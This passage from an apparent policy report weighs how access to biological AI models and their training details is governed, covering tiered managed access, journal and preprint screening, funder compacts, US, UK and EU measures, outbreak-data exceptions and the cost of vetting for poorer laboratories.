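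*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers of access OpenAI offered by late 2026. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for more advanced biology, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research model, and requires a separate approval. Organisations can't share their access with outsiders or build it into products for customers. This resembles NTI's upper levels, because OpenAI vets both the user and the purpose and keeps the weights.

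Carter and Butchello also warn about the scheme's limits. University laboratories in the United States can apply for an academic plan with free places, but the plan doesn't include the API. A laboratory in another country has to apply through an organisation with a business agreement. A small university in Africa or South Asia could meet every safety requirement and still find this route too expensive or complicated. OpenAI both sells access and decides who gets it, and a rejected applicant has no independent body to appeal to.

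OpenAI's launch announcement gives test results but no training settings. Users of its service never handle the weights, so publishing the hyperparameters would change nothing for them. OpenAI may have good reasons to vet users, but those reasons don't explain why it withholds the training settings.

### Who could set a norm

In 2024 developers of protein-design models made the first broad attempt to set their own norm. Nearly 200 scientists signed a statement that acknowledged the risk of misuse and listed voluntary commitments, such as buying DNA only from companies that screen orders. The commitments show that many developers take the problem seriously, but they apply only to signatories and don't require anyone to withhold a model or its training details. The survey that found so few safeguards came two years later.

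Journals have more power over individual papers because they can refuse to publish them, but at present they mostly encourage openness. Carter and Butchello report that most journals, and many funders, require authors to make data and tools public, and that several of the developers they interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what to restrict. One participant in the project suggested that journals create or support platforms for managed access, so that authors could meet a journal's rules without making everything public, as Microsoft's researchers did for their screening study through IBBIS.

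However, journals usually see a model late or not at all. Gitter told the workshop that many developers "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process", posting models and results on their own websites. Authors who do submit to journals often post a preprint first, as King and colleagues did. Workshop participants noted that preprint servers work quickly and lack clear guidelines for assessing risk. A server could ask authors a few screening questions and send the rare worrying paper to an expert. But a strict server would probably lose such papers to a more lenient server or a blog, so screening would work only if the main servers acted together.

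Funders can act earlier, because most academic developers need a grant before they can start. At the workshop, Jaime Yassif of NTI described the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI launched in 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. Its members promise to review biosecurity and biosafety risks before they fund a project. Hanke and colleagues point out that NTI's recent guidance for these reviews did not yet apply to computational work. Funders also can't influence a company that pays for its own research.

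Only governments can bind everyone, but Hanke and colleagues, writing in June 2026, found no legally binding requirements for reducing the misuse of biological models. In the United States, a 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly help design a dangerous pathogen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, and a year later they had not released a new one. Institutions therefore had little official guidance while the models improved considerably.

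The US government has also given its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a role in testing AI for biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* urges CAISI to decide which outcomes matter most, then identify the abilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. Tests chosen this way could provide the evidence that conditions for release require, but someone would still have to decide how the results affect what a developer can publish.

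The United Kingdom relies on guidance and new institutions. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, said in 2025 that researchers working with pathogens or toxins should consider how others might misuse their work, including work with AI. It encouraged them to seek independent advice but left the decisions largely to them and their universities.

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports £100 million for the lab and another £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description, adds that the lab will be an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have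 promised up to £200 million between them, largely in credits for using their models, and OpenAI will give the lab access through a Rosalind programme for biodefence.

The UK biosecurity lab could make openness less dangerous by improving defences, and its scientists will be able to use restricted models. But the government has not given it the job of deciding what developers may publish. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) describes a British strategy of setting up bodies outside government departments to study and use AI, in contrast to the EU's heavier regulation.

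The EU regulates biological models only lightly, since most of them probably fall outside the AI Act's documentation duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of risky synthetic DNA to check their customers. These checks would add a legal barrier at the laboratory stage and would work regardless of how much a model's developer had published about training.

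None of these measures sets a rule on whether to publish hyperparameters, so developers of biological models follow their own judgement or the policy of an employer, funder or journal.

### Vaccines and disease surveillance

Scientists who develop vaccines or track outbreaks need much of the data and many of the model abilities that worry biosecurity experts. A model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity could help researchers make a vaccine before a new variant spreads, but it could also help someone design such a variant.

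Managed access serves these scientists better than data exclusion does. Vaccine researchers can't use abilities that a developer has removed by filtering the training data, as with the open version of ESM3, but they could apply to use a model trained on the full data. That model would be more dangerous, however, and a single leak could spread it. The better option depends on how well the developer can protect the weights. For a university group with little security, leaving the data out may be wiser.

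Surveillance is harder to fit into any permission system because speed is so important. Under the proposed data levels, a laboratory that sequenced a new human virus would produce restricted data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want officials to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But early sequences may be most useful before anyone has declared an outbreak, when officials are still arguing about whether a few cases matter. An automatic exception, for instance when a laboratory reported an unknown virus in patients, would avoid that delay, but it would also make the data permanently public.

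Registration need not stop scientists from sharing sequences. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza and other viral genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. The lowest restricted level would require roughly the same. The stricter levels, which mostly cover laboratory measurements, would interfere less with the first response to an outbreak but more with later vaccine work.

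### Poorer institutions and the cost of vetting

Any test of legitimacy tends to favour people whose institutions are already well known. This was a central concern among the people Carter and Butchello interviewed. A new laboratory in a poor country may lack a familiar name or a long list of publications, and its scientists may use ordinary email accounts. One interviewee wanted a person to look at each application, because automatic checks would miss good explanations. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

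Open release avoids these problems because nobody has to ask permission, and a free API with simple registration keeps them small. But scientists who want to build their own models need more than an API, and under NTI's framework, they get the full model at the higher levels only after closer checks.

Human review is fairer but takes time. Suppose 3,000 people a year apply to use a model and each application takes half an hour to review. That comes to 1,500 hours a year, or nearly a full-time job. A company like OpenAI can pay for this, but a university group whose funding ended when it published the paper can't. Carter and Butchello report that high staff turnover makes even simple registration difficult to maintain. The smaller organisations they interviewed also mentioned the costs of hosting and of lawyers to write licences.

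Yassif told the workshop that managed access would "cost a lot of money" and that independent academics and small start-ups could not pay for it, so governments would have to help. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who follow the rules, and to pay for shared platforms where necessary. CEPI has already committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. Sharing a platform would spread the cost over many models, and scientists would have to prove who they are only once. But it would concentrate power over access. Some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government, for example.

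If nobody pays for vetting, developers must either release everything or withhold something. Hyperparameters are then tempting to withhold, because leaving a few lines out of a paper requires no money or effort from the developer, however much it burdens poorer laboratories. Funders could support a more useful precaution by paying for a shared registration system or requiring applicants to budget for managed access before training begins.
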